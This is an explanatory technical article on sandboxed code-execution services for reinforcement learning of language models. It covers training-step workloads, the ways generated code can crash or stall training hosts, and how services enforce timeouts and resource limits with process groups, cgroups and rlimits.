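# Isolated code-execution services for reinforcement learning of language models

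## What a code-execution service does in reinforcement learning

A code-execution service runs programs that a language model writes during training. It runs them separately from the training itself and returns what they printed or whether they passed their tests. Laboratories build these services for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The natural way to score an attempt at a programming task is to run the program, but nobody has read it beforehand, and generated programs are often wrong.

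The policy model is the model being trained. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including any code that runs during it, and the reward is the rollout's score. Training hosts are the machines that run the training process and contain the weights and the GPUs (the chips that do most of the arithmetic). A sandbox is an isolated environment for running one program or one task.

### One training step

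Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, describe the platform behind the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's training runs. They split the training loop into three stages: the policy model produces rollouts, the training software computes rewards, and the algorithm updates the weights. For a step with actual numbers in it, a good example is the recipe that Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, published for a system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University:

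1. The trainer draws a batch of 512 problems.
2. The policy model writes 16 separate answers to each problem, which makes 8,192 rollouts.
3. The trainer computes a reward for every rollout. DAPO's problems are mathematical and have whole-number answers, so a simple rule can check them. Where the task is to write a program, this is the point at which the program runs.
4. The trainer compares each reward with the rewards of the other 15 answers to the same problem.
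5. The algorithm makes 16 successive updates to the weights, and the next step starts with the changed model.

The comparison in step 4 comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that most of the systems described here use in some form. It turns each reward into a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

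Suppose 4 of the 16 programs pass their tests and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update makes the passing programs more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, the rewards are identical and there is nothing to learn from, so DAPO drops the problem and draws another. Because each advantage is relative to the group, one wrong verdict from the execution service changes the advantages of all 16 programs.

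The stages can overlap. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training at Amazon that updates the weights as soon as some groups have their rewards, while other rollouts are still running.

### Three reasons to run code

The simplest job is grading short programs. The policy model answers a programming problem with text that contains a program. SandboxFusion, a widely used execution service that ByteDance released with *FullStack Bench* (2024), a set of programming problems for testing models, works in a typical way. It extracts the program from the text, combines it with test code, runs the result and checks the return code, where zero normally means that the tests passed. Contest problems usually come with inputs and expected outputs instead of test code, so the service gives the program an input and compares its output with the expected one. These runs are stateless, meaning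 the service doesn't need to keep anything from one run for the next.

Code can also run in the middle of a rollout. In a tool call, the policy model pauses its reasoning, requests the execution of some code, and reads the result before continuing. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model this way at Microsoft. Their paper, *rStar2-Agent*, includes an example problem concerning the smallest prime *p* for which some number of the form *n*⁴ + 1 is divisible by *p*². The model writes a search program, and the service returns the pair (17, 110). The model then writes a second program to check that 110⁴ + 1 is divisible by 289, the square of 17. The service returns "True", and the model answers 110.

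The reward in rStar2-Agent depends only on the final answer, but the model reasons from the results of its intermediate programs, so the service has to report failures as accurately as successes. It can return printed output, a success without output, an error message, or a timeout notice. Shang and colleagues found that under ordinary GRPO, even in correctly answered rollouts, the share of faulty tool calls levelled off at around 10% for one model and 15% for another.

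Software-engineering tasks need a stateful sandbox, in which each command starts from the state the previous one left. At Amazon, each task consists of an issue to fix, a code repository at a fixed version, a set of tests, and an image (a package of files containing the software the repository needs). The service starts a sandbox from the image, and the policy model works in it over many turns, running commands and editing files. When the model stops, the trainer extracts the changes as a patch, applies the patch in a second sandbox from the same image, and runs the tests there. The reward goes to the learner, and the trainer releases both sandboxes.

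A single software rollout contains both tool calls and grading. Unlike in the mathematics example, the service must preserve state between these steps, including edited files, installed packages, and perhaps a database that the model started ten turns earlier.

### Where the volume comes from

One short program is hardly any load for a modern computer. A training step multiplies it. Take DAPO's batch of 512 problems with 16 attempts each, or 8,192 rollouts, and suppose that every rollout makes three tool calls:

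512 × 16 × 3 = 24,576 runs in one step

If each attempt is instead a program that the service grades on 20 tests, the count is

512 × 16 × 20 = 163,840 test runs in one step

These figures are illustrative, but most of the inputs are ordinary. *HeaPA* (2026) uses the same 512 by 16 batch in a mathematics run built on verl, an open-source framework for reinforcement learning of language models. Three tool calls per rollout is also about right. Shang and colleagues generate 32 rollouts for each of 512 problems, discarding half before the update, and report up to 45,000 tool calls in a step, or about 2.7 per rollout. Over their 510 training steps, 24,576 runs a step would total 12.5 million.

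The least certain assumption is the 20 tests per problem. The problems in *FullStack Bench* have 4.5 tests on average, which would lower the second figure to about 37,000. Batch sizes also vary. *Replicating DeepCoder with Tinker*, an example from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses 128 problems with 8 attempts each, so it produces only 1,024 programs per step.

The measured workload of a training step also depends on whether one counts tests, runs or requests. Twenty unit tests can sit in a single file and run as one program, so that 163,840 tests need only 8,192 runs. Contest-style tests generally need a separate run for each input. *Code-A1* (2026) sends all the execution work of a training step to SandboxFusion in a single request. One service's "requests per step" therefore can't be compared with another's "tests per step" without knowing how each trainer groups its work.

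Software tasks produce fewer runs, but each occupies a machine for much longer, and demand is usefully measured by the number of sandboxes. A single job at DeepSeek may request up to 32,000 sandboxes, and training the model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) raised demand to millions at once.

### From trainer to sandbox and back

These services all work in much the same way. The trainer sends a request over the network, often to an ordinary web address. The request contains the program, its language if the service supports several, and limits on time and memory. It waits in a queue until a scheduler assigns it to a machine with spare capacity. There, a worker process, which runs one submitted program at a time, executes the code in a sandbox. The service then sends the trainer the return code, the printed output, and any error message.

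The exchange is longer for a stateful sandbox. One request creates the sandbox, later requests go to the same sandbox, and a final request removes it.

Connecting a trainer to the service takes little work. In verl's *Sandbox Fusion Example*, the settings are the service's address, a cap of 256 simultaneous requests, and a memory limit of 1,024 megabytes per sandbox. The service has to work in parallel. If each of the 24,576 runs took one second, they would take almost seven hours one after another, but 96 seconds at 256 at a time. Even 96 seconds is a long time to leave expensive GPUs idle, although in practice the calls are spread over the rollouts and some of the waiting overlaps with other work.

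A code-execution service can be separate from training in several ways. Microsoft's service for rStar2-Agent runs on the CPU cores of the training cluster, so it is separate software more than a separate machine. The default set-up from Thinking Machines starts SandboxFusion on the user's own computer. DeepSeek separates them most, with its training servers and sandboxes on different networks that can reach each other only through one gateway, which handles every request.

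### Some operating-system terms

The differences between sandboxes are largely differences in how much of an operating system they share.

The kernel is the program at the core of an operating system. It controls the processor, memory, disks and network, and other programs reach the hardware through it. A process is a running program with its own memory. A thread is a sequence of instructions inside a process, and one process can have many threads that share its memory.

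A container is a group of processes with its own view of files and the network. It looks like a separate computer to the programs inside, but it shares the kernel of the machine it runs on with all the other containers there. A virtual machine is a computer imitated in software. It runs a complete operating system, including its own kernel, so it usually needs more memory and takes longer to start than a container.

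A microVM is a small virtual machine built to start quickly. Amazon's Firecracker is the best-known example. AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology* explains that existing virtualization did not suit event-driven work that may last only briefly. Tool calls are usually this kind of work. Other designs, such as Google's gVisor, fall between containers and microVMs. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* explains that Firecracker runs a full guest operating system in every microVM, whereas gVisor intercepts many of a program's requests to the kernel and handles them in an ordinary process.

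DeepSeek uses several kinds of sandbox. Short stateless programs go to containers that are already running, most software tasks get their own container, security tasks get microVMs, and tasks that need a complete commercial operating system, such as Android, get a full virtual machine.

### A short history

In 2021 OpenAI built a sandbox to evaluate Codex, an early code-writing model, on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) describe the sandbox in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. It used gVisor and firewall rules that blocked every connection except those that controlled the experiment. Researchers who later trained code models by reinforcement learning were often less careful. In *A Framework for Training Large Language Models for Code Generation*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, from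 ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, criticize existing work for running generated code locally without proper isolation. They built an early execution service for code rewards, in which each container ran one program at a time and the number of containers grew with demand. The service stored the tests, so the trainer had to send only a problem's identifier and the program. In December 2024 ByteDance released SandboxFusion, which supports 23 languages through one web interface and needs only one server. The framework verl, which several of Zhang's co-authors also helped to create, adopted it as a remote service, first for grading and then for tool calls. According to verl's *Sandbox Fusion Tool Integration*, similar projects had previously run reward code in local processes. The developers of verl have since removed the built-in tool and left users to write their own on the same pattern,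 but SandboxFusion is still the default in the recipe from Thinking Machines. DeepSeek and Amazon have built much larger platforms, DSec and Sandman, for long software tasks.

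## What can go wrong when the code runs on the training host

The simplest arrangement has no execution service. When a rollout contains a program, the trainer starts a Python process on the training host and waits for the result. That process shares the host's memory, processor cores, disk and kernel with the training run, and usually runs with the same user permissions. A faulty program can therefore damage things unrelated to its task.

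A model's code can crash the training host by accident. Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on hacking exercises and tracked how often its Python ran without an error. The share rose from about 39% to 56%, so the trained model's code still failed more than 40% of the time. Most such failures only produce an error message, but a few crash the machine.

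Shang and colleagues at Microsoft moved code execution out of the trainer for safety and speed. Generated code may contain bugs, uncontrolled threads, or calls to external libraries that are hard to kill, which they considered "a severe risk to the main training process". Thousands of tool calls in one batch also overwhelm the host's CPUs while the GPUs sit idle.

### Crashes and deadlocks in the training process

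The risk is greatest when the trainer runs generated code inside its own process, for instance with Python's `exec` function. An invalid memory access in a library written in C then ends the whole process, because the trainer can't catch it the way it catches an ordinary Python error. Contest programmers often raise Python's recursion limit, and in many versions of Python a deep enough recursion then crashes the interpreter.

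A program can cause a deadlock if it starts threads that keep running after its main part has finished. In standard Python, a thread must hold a global lock to execute Python code, so only one thread can do so at a time. If a leftover thread enters a long library call without releasing the lock, the trainer's own threads stop.

Training on many GPUs generally uses one process per GPU, and these processes exchange results at fixed points where each waits for all the others, so one stalled process stalls the whole run. The hang can then turn into a crash, as in a user's log in the PyTorch forum thread *DDP training stuck and killed in the middle of a random epoch*. A monitoring thread made no progress for 600 seconds, its process aborted, and the launcher terminated all the other processes. The error message lists a thread holding the global lock as one possible cause. The log contains no evidence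 that generated code was involved, but a runaway thread from a generated program could have the same effect.

### Memory, processors, disk and kernel

Running the program in a separate process protects the trainer from most of these crashes. The two processes still share a machine.

Muzsai and colleagues gave their model a Python server that kept variables between calls. One generated program tried to build a list of every six-character ASCII string. With 95 printable characters, there are 95⁶, or about 735 billion, such strings, which would need 44 terabytes at roughly 60 bytes each. The server ran the program without any check, memory ran out, and the container crashed. Trying every combination is sensible in a hacking exercise, and with lowercase letters alone the list would need only about 19 gigabytes. The training run used only one GPU and 32 rollouts per step. When the same researchers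 tested models without further training, hints about the solution led the smaller ones to write brute-force scripts, which also exhausted memory and crashed the environment.

In that case only the container crashed. When a Linux machine as a whole runs out of memory, the kernel kills a process to free some, and it tends to pick one that uses a lot. On a training host that could easily be the trainer. Rewards may go wrong even before the kernel kills anything. The instructions for OpenAI's *human-eval*, the test harness for the HumanEval benchmark, warn that correct programs can fail when memory is short.

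The programs can also take processor time from the trainer, which needs the same cores to prepare batches and send work to the GPUs. Many numerical libraries start one thread per core by default, so 100 programs on a 96-core machine can create 9,600 threads. The kernel limits the number of processes, and a script that keeps launching copies of itself (a "fork bomb") can reach that limit, after which the trainer can't start new processes either.

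A single harmless command can fill the disk. At DeepSeek, a model ran `yes`, a standard utility that prints the letter "y" until something stops it. The platform recorded all output for the trainer to fetch later, and Huang and colleagues report that the recording grew to tens of gigabytes. On a training host, a full disk could stop the trainer from saving its next checkpoint (a stored copy of the weights).

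At DeepSeek, a model crashed the kernel by searching files for text. It ran `grep` recursively from the root directory, and the search reached `/proc`, where the kernel generates each file's contents when a program reads it instead of storing them on disk. Reading one of these files, `/proc/kpagecgroup`, triggered a kernel bug. The command only read files, so limits on memory or disk would not have prevented the crash. Another model, working on a security task, ran its attack commands in its own container instead of sending them to the target machine, and crashed the kernel its container was running on. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, which put another boundary between these crashes and the physical machine. On a training host without that boundary, either crash would also have ended the training process.

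Huang and colleagues attribute these failures to "ordinary commands and execution mistakes". Models with access to a command line have more ways to make such mistakes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training a model with 14 billion parameters on about 280 software tasks, reports attempts to use `chattr`, a command that can make files immutable. If the service later tries to delete such a file, the deletion will fail.

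Some of these dangers remain when the code runs on other machines. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which large container images nearly filled the sandbox hosts' disks and triggered frequent clean-ups while programs were running. In such a design, the training process does not share a disk with the sandboxes, but it still depends on their results.

There are no good figures for how often generated code brings down a training host, and the accidents above are anecdotes from teams that chose to publish them. *The Missing Half* (2026), a paper on safety risks during training, lists slow operations, excessive memory use and large files as dangers even where a sandbox exists. It also says that the risks it studies need specific conditions and may not appear in every project. The number of runs is a better reason to expect trouble, because at the 24,576 runs per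 step calculated earlier, a fault that occurs once in a million runs will appear about every 41 steps.

### GPUs waiting for a hung call

A program that never finishes can be expensive without damaging anything. In synchronous training, the algorithm updates the weights only after every rollout in the batch has finished. Suppose one call hangs for 10 minutes on a cluster of 64 GPUs, the size Shang and colleagues used, and the other rollouts are already complete:

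64 GPUs × 10 minutes = 640 GPU-minutes ≈ 10.7 GPU-hours

Five calls that hang at the same time delay training no more than one does, since the cluster waits for them together, but hangs in different steps add up. If one call hung for 10 minutes in each of the 510 steps of that Microsoft run, the delays would total 85 hours, compared with one week for the actual run. With 24,576 calls per step, one hung call per step would be a failure rate of about 0.004%.

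Asynchronous training wastes less GPU time, because the GPUs can work on other rollouts while one hangs. A time limit also helps. With the 30-second default in verl's documented tool, the same hang would waste about half a GPU-hour, provided the limit actually stops the program, which is hard to ensure.

Code that the researchers chose themselves can hang as well. Shang and colleagues found that their checker for mathematical answers occasionally ran for so long that it blocked rollouts, so they moved it to the execution service too. They also removed problems with enormous answers, such as 6.5 × 10^27330467, because these could make the checker time out.

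### Weights and credentials

A program with the trainer's permissions can read whatever the trainer can read, which may include the model weights, the expected answers to the training problems, and passwords or keys for cloud storage. These passwords and keys are often stored in environment variables (named settings that a process receives when it starts). A program that prints its environment to find a missing setting would copy them into its output, which could end up in the training logs. A wrong file path could also destroy a checkpoint, because opening an existing file for writing in Python normally empties it first.

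Generated code may also be malicious, even when nobody requests malicious code. Codex learned from public code on GitHub, and Chen and colleagues point out that GitHub contains malicious programs. They designed OpenAI's sandbox to prevent generated code from modifying the host, remaining on it after the run, reading sensitive resources, or sending data out.

Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025), in *SandboxEval*, report anecdotally that individual researchers sometimes run model-generated code directly on machines such as personal laptops, perhaps under deadline pressure. They also wrote 51 tests that imitate what harmful code might try, and ran them on Dyff, an open-source system for evaluating AI models. Dyff's configuration largely worked as its developers intended, but the tests revealed environment variables inside the container that needed further investigation. Code in a container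 can read any host secrets that someone has passed into it, and can steal them much more easily if it can also reach the network.

### The case for a local subprocess

Many projects still run generated code locally, and *The Missing Half* reports that several open-source repositories for reinforcement learning on code have no sandbox. Running code locally is attractive because a subprocess (a child process that the trainer starts for one program) needs no server, network connection or shared queue, and a researcher can reproduce a failed run with one command.

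Running the code on the training host can also be fast enough. In OpenAI's example for *human-eval*, the harness checks 32,800 programs in 16 minutes and 11 seconds, or about 34 per second. At that rate, the 1,024 programs per step in Thinking Machines' recipe would take about 30 seconds. A batch of 8,192 would take about four minutes, which is a long time to leave a cluster idle.

Another reason to run code locally, even in larger training runs, is to make results comparable with a benchmark's. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepCoder, a coding model with 14 billion parameters, for two and a half weeks on 32 GPUs. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B*, the team used both a remote sandbox service and a restricted local subprocess. The local version copied the evaluation method of LiveCodeBench, a standard coding benchmark, so that results would be directly comparable.

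HumanEval's harness shows what a subprocess of this kind can and can't do. A version that Hugging Face adapted from OpenAI's code works as follows:

1. The parent process starts a child process and waits for at most one second longer than the program's time limit.
2. The child creates a temporary directory and moves into it.
3. The child calls a guard function named `reliability_guard`.
4. It sets an alarm for the time limit, suppresses printed output, and runs the program together with its tests.
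5. The child records "passed", "timed out", or "failed" with an error message. The parent kills the child if it is still running, and if there is no result it records a timeout.

A crash in native code therefore ends only the child, although the harness reports it as a timeout.

The guard function disables about thirty Python functions by replacing them with `None`, an empty value. These include the usual functions for deleting or renaming files and for killing or starting processes. It also sets one common family of numerical libraries to use a single thread. These changes are meant to stop a badly written program from interfering with its test, for instance by deleting files or starting a fork bomb.

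OpenAI's programmers nevertheless wrote in capitals that the function is "NOT a security sandbox". They also disabled the line in their own release that executes the program, so that users would have to read the warning before enabling it. The reason for the warning is that the guard changes names inside Python and leaves the process's permissions alone. Python's `os.kill`, for example, is a second name for a function in a lower-level module called `posix`, where it still works. The program can also open files, read environment variables and make network connections as before. Most of the dangers described above remain:

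| Danger | Protection in HumanEval's harness | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Crash in the program | Ends only the child process | Very little |
| Endless loop | Alarm, then the parent kills the child | Any processes that the child managed to start |
| Memory | Optional limit, off by default | The whole host |
| Processor | One thread in some numerical libraries | Threads that the program starts itself |
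| Disk | Temporary directory, deleted after a normal finish | Files elsewhere, and leftovers from killed programs |
| Kernel bugs | None | The whole host |
| Weights and credentials | None against reading | Everything the trainer's user can read |

The guard also makes correct solutions fail if they call a function it has disabled, such as `os.getcwd`, which returns the current directory. This restriction matters little for HumanEval's short functions but rules out most software-engineering tasks.

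Local execution can be much better protected than this. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a local runner built on Bubblewrap, a tool that uses the same Linux features as containers. The runner gives each program a fresh temporary file system, reduced privileges and resource limits, and cleans up its processes afterwards. According to the paper, this is reasonable for rewards that depend only on whether a program passes its tests. But the programs still share a kernel and processor cores with other work on the host, so measurements of their speed are unreliable. With a limit of 0.1 seconds, the local runner scored an ordinary model above one trained to write faster code, while calibrated measurements reversed the order. If the reward depends on speed, training on a busy host can therefore reward the wrong programs.

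A guarded subprocess with its memory limit turned on is reasonable for short Python problems with pass-or-fail tests, if the machine has no valuable credentials and losing it would set the work back only an afternoon. It is a poor choice once the model can use a command line or a hang can idle a whole cluster. Even for small experiments, it saves only a little effort compared with an isolated service. Users of the Thinking Machines recipe who don't want to run SandboxFusion themselves can install an extra package and change one setting to send the code to the cloud provider Modal. The default is 32 sandboxes at a time.

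## Stopping code that does not stop by itself

The hard part of enforcing a timeout is ending the program together with everything it has started, and most ways of doing so leave something running. An execution service can interrupt a program from inside Python, abandon its thread, kill its process, kill a group of processes, kill a whole Linux control group, or destroy the sandbox. The more forceful methods leave less behind, but they destroy more of the state that a software task may still need.

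A short program shows the differences:

```python
import subprocess, numpy as np
subprocess.Popen(["python3", "-m", "http.server"])
np.linalg.eigvals(np.random.rand(8000, 8000))
```

The second line starts a small web server as a separate process and does not wait for it to finish. The third line computes the eigenvalues of a large matrix in a compiled numerical library. Suppose the computation needs ten minutes and the time limit is ten seconds.

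### Alarms and threads inside Python

The lightest method is an alarm. Before the program starts, the harness sets a kernel timer that sends the process a signal (a numbered notification) after ten seconds. The harness also registers a handler, a function that raises an exception when the signal arrives. The exception stops an endless loop written in Python, and the harness can then run the next program in the same process.

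The alarm does not stop the example. According to the documentation for Python's *signal* module, an arriving signal only sets a flag, and the interpreter runs the handler later, between two of its own instructions. The whole eigenvalue computation runs inside one such instruction, so the exception comes 590 seconds late. The alarm has no effect on the web server.

Even a pure Python program can accidentally defeat the alarm. The alarm's handler raises an exception at whatever line the main thread has reached. If that line is inside a `try` block followed by a bare `except:`, the program catches the timeout like any other error and keeps running. A process can have only one such alarm pending, so a program that sets its own cancels the harness's. Only the main thread can install a handler, so a trainer that grades programs in a pool of threads gets a `ValueError` when it tries to install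 one.

The harness could instead run the program in a separate thread and stop waiting after ten seconds, but the thread would keep running because Python has no function that ends a thread from outside. The function `pthread_kill` only sends a signal to a thread, and the signal's handler still runs in the main thread. According to the Python documentation, the only reason to use it on a Python thread is to make a system call (a request to the kernel) fail while the thread is waiting for it.

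In the example, the harness would report the timeout on time, but the computation would keep a processor core busy for another 590 seconds. If this happened in 1% of the 24,576 runs calculated earlier for one training step, the abandoned threads would use about 40 core-hours per step.

### Killing the process and its group

The kernel can end a process without cooperation from the code running in it. A program may ignore SIGTERM, the usual request to finish, but it cannot catch, block or ignore SIGKILL. The HumanEval harness relies on SIGKILL when its alarm fails. In the example, SIGKILL ends the process running the eigenvalue computation, including all its threads, and the kernel reclaims its memory.

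The web server keeps running and listening on port 8000, because killing a Linux process does not kill its children. If the same worker later runs a program from another rollout that starts a server on that port, the program fails with "Address already in use".

A surviving child process can also hang the worker. Programs usually send their output to the worker through a pipe, and a child process inherits its parent's end of that pipe. The worker reaches the end of the output only after every process with the writing end open has closed it. If the worker kills the program and then reads to the end of its output, it will wait for the web server, which never exits, so the call hangs even though the time limit worked. To prevent this, the worker needs a deadline for reading the output as well as for running the program.

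Process groups solve most of this problem. If the worker starts the program as the leader of a new group, the web server joins the group automatically, and one signal to the group kills both. But a process can leave its group by starting a new session. People do this, often with the command `setsid`, so that a server outlives the shell that launched it. In the example, adding `start_new_session=True` to the second line would take the server out of the group, and the signal would no longer reach it.

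Yan and colleagues tested these cases on the daemon that Amazon's Sandman uses to run the trainer's commands, a small server program inside each sandbox. Early versions of the daemon left up to two child processes behind after a timeout. A version that killed the command's whole process group cleaned up fully in seven of eight scenarios. In the eighth, a child process in its own session kept running. Sandman can find and kill such a process with a separate check that it runs when it recycles a sandbox for grading.

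### Killing a control group

A control group, or cgroup, is a set of processes that the Linux kernel tracks and limits together. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's reference documentation on cgroups, states that every process belongs to exactly one cgroup and that a new process starts in its parent's. Starting a new session changes the process group but not the cgroup. To enforce a timeout, a worker can therefore create a cgroup for each run, start the program in it, and later find all the program's descendants there.

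On newer kernels, the worker can kill everything in a cgroup by writing 1 to its `cgroup.kill` file. The kernel then sends SIGKILL to every process in the cgroup and in any cgroups below it. This works even against a fork bomb, which can create processes faster than the worker can read the cgroup's process list and kill them one by one. The kernel developer Christian Brauner explains in the commit that added the file that the kernel marks the cgroup before the killing starts, and any child process created while the mark is set receives SIGKILL immediately.

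This ends every process in the example, including a web server in its own session. Before accepting another program, the worker should confirm that no live process remains by checking that the `populated` field in `cgroup.events` is 0.

Some processes can still end up outside the cgroup. A program with write access to the right cgroup files can move itself to another cgroup, so the sandbox must not grant that access. A program can also get a running service to start a new process, which belongs to the service's cgroup.

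If a worker sends SIGKILL to a `docker run` command, the container keeps running, because the command only sends a request to Docker's background service to start it. In *code-judge*, the repository of the open-source execution service Code Judge, 0xWJ suggests `docker run` as one way to isolate each program. 0xWJ also suggests Bubblewrap, which launches the program as a descendant of the worker. The recommended settings include `--die-with-parent`, so the sandbox ends when the process that launched it dies.

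If a whole stateful sandbox is one cgroup, killing it to stop one slow command also kills any database or server the model left running. Sandman deliberately preserves background processes between calls, so killing only the command's process group is reasonable there, even though a child in its own session can survive. For stateless runs, killing the cgroup is clearly better because there is nothing to preserve.

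### Processes waiting inside the kernel

SIGKILL does not always work at once. A process in a system call is executing kernel code, and it normally dies only on the way back to its own code. Brauner notes this for the children of a fork bomb, which die as soon as they return from the kernel. The delay is usually imperceptible because the kernel can interrupt most waits, but not all. For example, a read from a failing disk or an unresponsive network drive may block until the hardware or the remote server answers.

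If the example loaded its matrix from such a drive, the process could survive every method described so far. Linux tools show such a process in state "D" (uninterruptible sleep), its cgroup remains populated, and sending more signals has no effect.

Destroying the container does not help either, since its processes run on the host's kernel and the container software removes them with the same SIGKILL. A virtual machine is generally a single process on the host, so killing that process also removes the guest's kernel and anything waiting in it. This fails only if the virtual machine's process is itself stuck in the host's kernel. Being able to remove stuck code this way is one argument for microVMs over containers.

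Destroying a sandbox of any kind also discards its edited files and installed packages, so for a software task it usually ends the rollout. A service should first try the narrowest kill that could work, then check for surviving processes and destroy the sandbox only if it finds some. In either case, it should answer the trainer at the deadline. The clean-up can continue after the reply, as long as the scheduler sends no new programs to that worker until it finishes.

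### Limits on memory, processes, processor time and output

A program can do plenty of damage within ten seconds, so a service also limits what it may consume. Linux has two families of limits. Cgroup limits apply to all the processes in a cgroup together, while the older resource limits, whose names begin with `RLIMIT`, mostly apply to each process separately. When a program reaches a limit, the symptom often looks like a different problem:

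| Limit | Setting | What happens to the program | Where the service can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, whole cgroup | `memory.max` | SIGKILL, with no error message | `oom_kill` count in `memory.events` |
| Memory, one process | `RLIMIT_DATA` | The allocation fails, usually with a `MemoryError` in Python | The error message |
| Processes and threads | `pids.max` | It can't start another ("Resource temporarily unavailable") | `max` count in `pids.events` |
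| Total processor time | `RLIMIT_CPU` | SIGXCPU, later SIGKILL | The signal number in the exit status |
| Share of the processor | `cpu.max` | It runs more slowly | `nr_throttled` count in `cpu.stat` |
| Captured output | The service's own cap | Depends on the service | The service's own byte count |

**Memory.** A program has the same exit status whether a worker kills it for running too long or the kernel kills it for using too much memory, because both use SIGKILL. The `oom_kill` counter distinguishes the two cases. By default, the kernel might kill only one process in the cgroup. If that process is a child, its parent may continue with part of its work missing. Heo describes a setting, `memory.oom.group`, that makes the kernel kill all the processes in the cgroup together.

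A per-process limit is more useful to the policy model during tool calls, because a failed allocation produces an error message the model can read and respond to. According to Arch Linux's copy of the manual page, `RLIMIT_DATA` has since Linux 4.7 also covered `mmap`, the system call through which large arrays generally get their memory. But ten processes with a limit of 1 gigabyte each can together use 10 gigabytes. Setting both limits, with the per-process one slightly lower, gives most programs a readable error and still protects the machine.

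**Process count.** A fork bomb is likely to use up the available process IDs before it reaches a memory limit, so the kernel has a separate control for them, `pids.max`. This limit also counts threads. If it is lower than the number of cores, a numerical library that starts one thread per core may fail before it computes anything.

The older `RLIMIT_NPROC` is a poor substitute. It counts all of a user's processes together, according to CS50's *getrlimit, setrlimit, prlimit* manual page, so programs running under the same account can exhaust each other's allowance. The kernel also doesn't enforce it for processes with certain administrator privileges.

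`RLIMIT_CPU` limits processor time, which is only the time a process spends computing. At the soft limit the kernel sends SIGXCPU, which ends the program unless the program catches it. According to the Linux manual page *getrlimit(2)*, the kernel then repeats the signal every second until the hard limit, where it sends SIGKILL. A sleeping program uses almost no processor time and may never reach the limit. Four busy threads use ten seconds of processor time in 2.5 seconds of elapsed time. A limit on processor time therefore can't replace one on elapsed time.

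`cpu.max` limits a cgroup's processor time but does not kill its processes. With the setting `50000 100000`, a cgroup may use 50,000 microseconds of processor time in every 100,000, or half a core. A program that needs six seconds of computation then takes twelve, so a ten-second timeout kills it. The program looks inefficient unless somebody checks the throttling count.

A pipe that carries a program's output to the worker holds only a small amount of data, typically 64 kilobytes on Linux. If the worker stops reading when it has collected enough, the pipe fills up, the program blocks on its next `print`, and a program that might have finished correctly times out. If the worker keeps all the output, it eventually runs out of memory or disk, as happened at DeepSeek with the `yes` command.

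### How Sandman handles commands

Sandman's daemon avoids both problems by keeping output up to a cap, then reading and discarding the rest. Yan and colleagues tested this version and an older one by running a command with endless output under a memory limit of 2 gibibytes. The older version kept all the output, and the kernel killed it after 9.63 seconds. The newer one read 5,264 mebibytes, and the command ran until its normal timeout at 20.01 seconds.

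For software tasks, draining output beyond the cap is better than killing the command, though killing it would be simpler. A test suite that prints too much may still pass, and draining lets the daemon return its real exit status.

Sandman runs commands in one long-lived shell to preserve the working directory and environment. Because the shell doesn't exit after each command, the daemon needs a separate status message to learn the result. An older version misread this message when it arrived in pieces. In a reproduction of the fault, it reported all 200 failing commands as successful. The current daemon accepts only a complete message, and if it can't get one, it restarts the shell, which loses the shell's state. Amazon's production training campaigns used the faulty version, and the surviving records don't show how often it misreported a command.

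Some commands that appear to hang are incomplete. In a shell, a here-document passes the following lines to a command as input until an end marker appears. Models sometimes omit the marker, and the shell then waits for lines that never come. The older daemon waited 300 seconds before reporting a timeout. The newer one has the shell check each command's syntax before running it, and this check rejected the observed cases in about 4 milliseconds. It adds about 2 milliseconds to each valid command, so about 150,000 checks take as long as one 300-second wait.

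After a timeout, leftover child processes made some sandboxes unable to run commands, even though they still passed their health checks. The Amazon team added the process-group kill and began testing sandboxes by running something in them. Later production runs had fewer hangs, but this was not a controlled comparison.

Sandman doesn't resend a command that times out, because the trainer has no way to determine how much of it ran before the timeout. For example, a command might append a line to a configuration file and then start a slow build. If the build timed out and the service repeated the whole command, the file would contain the line twice, with no indication of this to the model. Safe retries would require the daemon to detect a repeated request, for instance by an identifier, and return the earlier result, but Sandman's daemon has no such mechanism for commands. Similarly, a request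 to create a sandbox may appear to fail but leave a sandbox running.

Default limits can also be wrong. A grader at Amazon omitted the time limit from its requests. The daemon therefore applied its default of 300 seconds, which cut long test suites short and made even the reference solutions fail. They passed again when the team regraded them with a limit of 1,800 seconds. Sandman no longer grades if the limit is missing.

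### Time in the queue and time running

The time limits described so far start when the program starts. The trainer's timeout starts earlier, when it sends the request, and during a burst of requests the program may wait much longer for a worker than it takes to run. If one limit covers both the wait and the run, the service will report timeouts for fast programs because it was busy.

Code Judge, which Microsoft's rStar2-Agent uses to run its tool calls, reports the two cases separately. When a run fails, the response may contain one of three codes:

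- `worker_timeout` means that the program ran for too long.
- `queue_timeout` means that the request took too long to be processed, usually because the workers were busy.
- `internal_error` means that the service itself failed, for instance because its queue database was down.

RLinf's *Reinforcement Learning Training for rStar2*, a guide to reproducing the Microsoft experiment in another framework, uses 64 workers and an execution limit of 4, presumably in seconds. Suppose 1,000 programs arrive at once and all of them loop forever. The workers need 16 rounds to get through them:

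1,000 ÷ 64 ≈ 15.6, so 16 rounds × 4 seconds = 64 seconds

The last round starts after 60 seconds. A ten-second limit that began with the request would expire before any program in that round started, even though a correct program might need only a tenth of a second to run.

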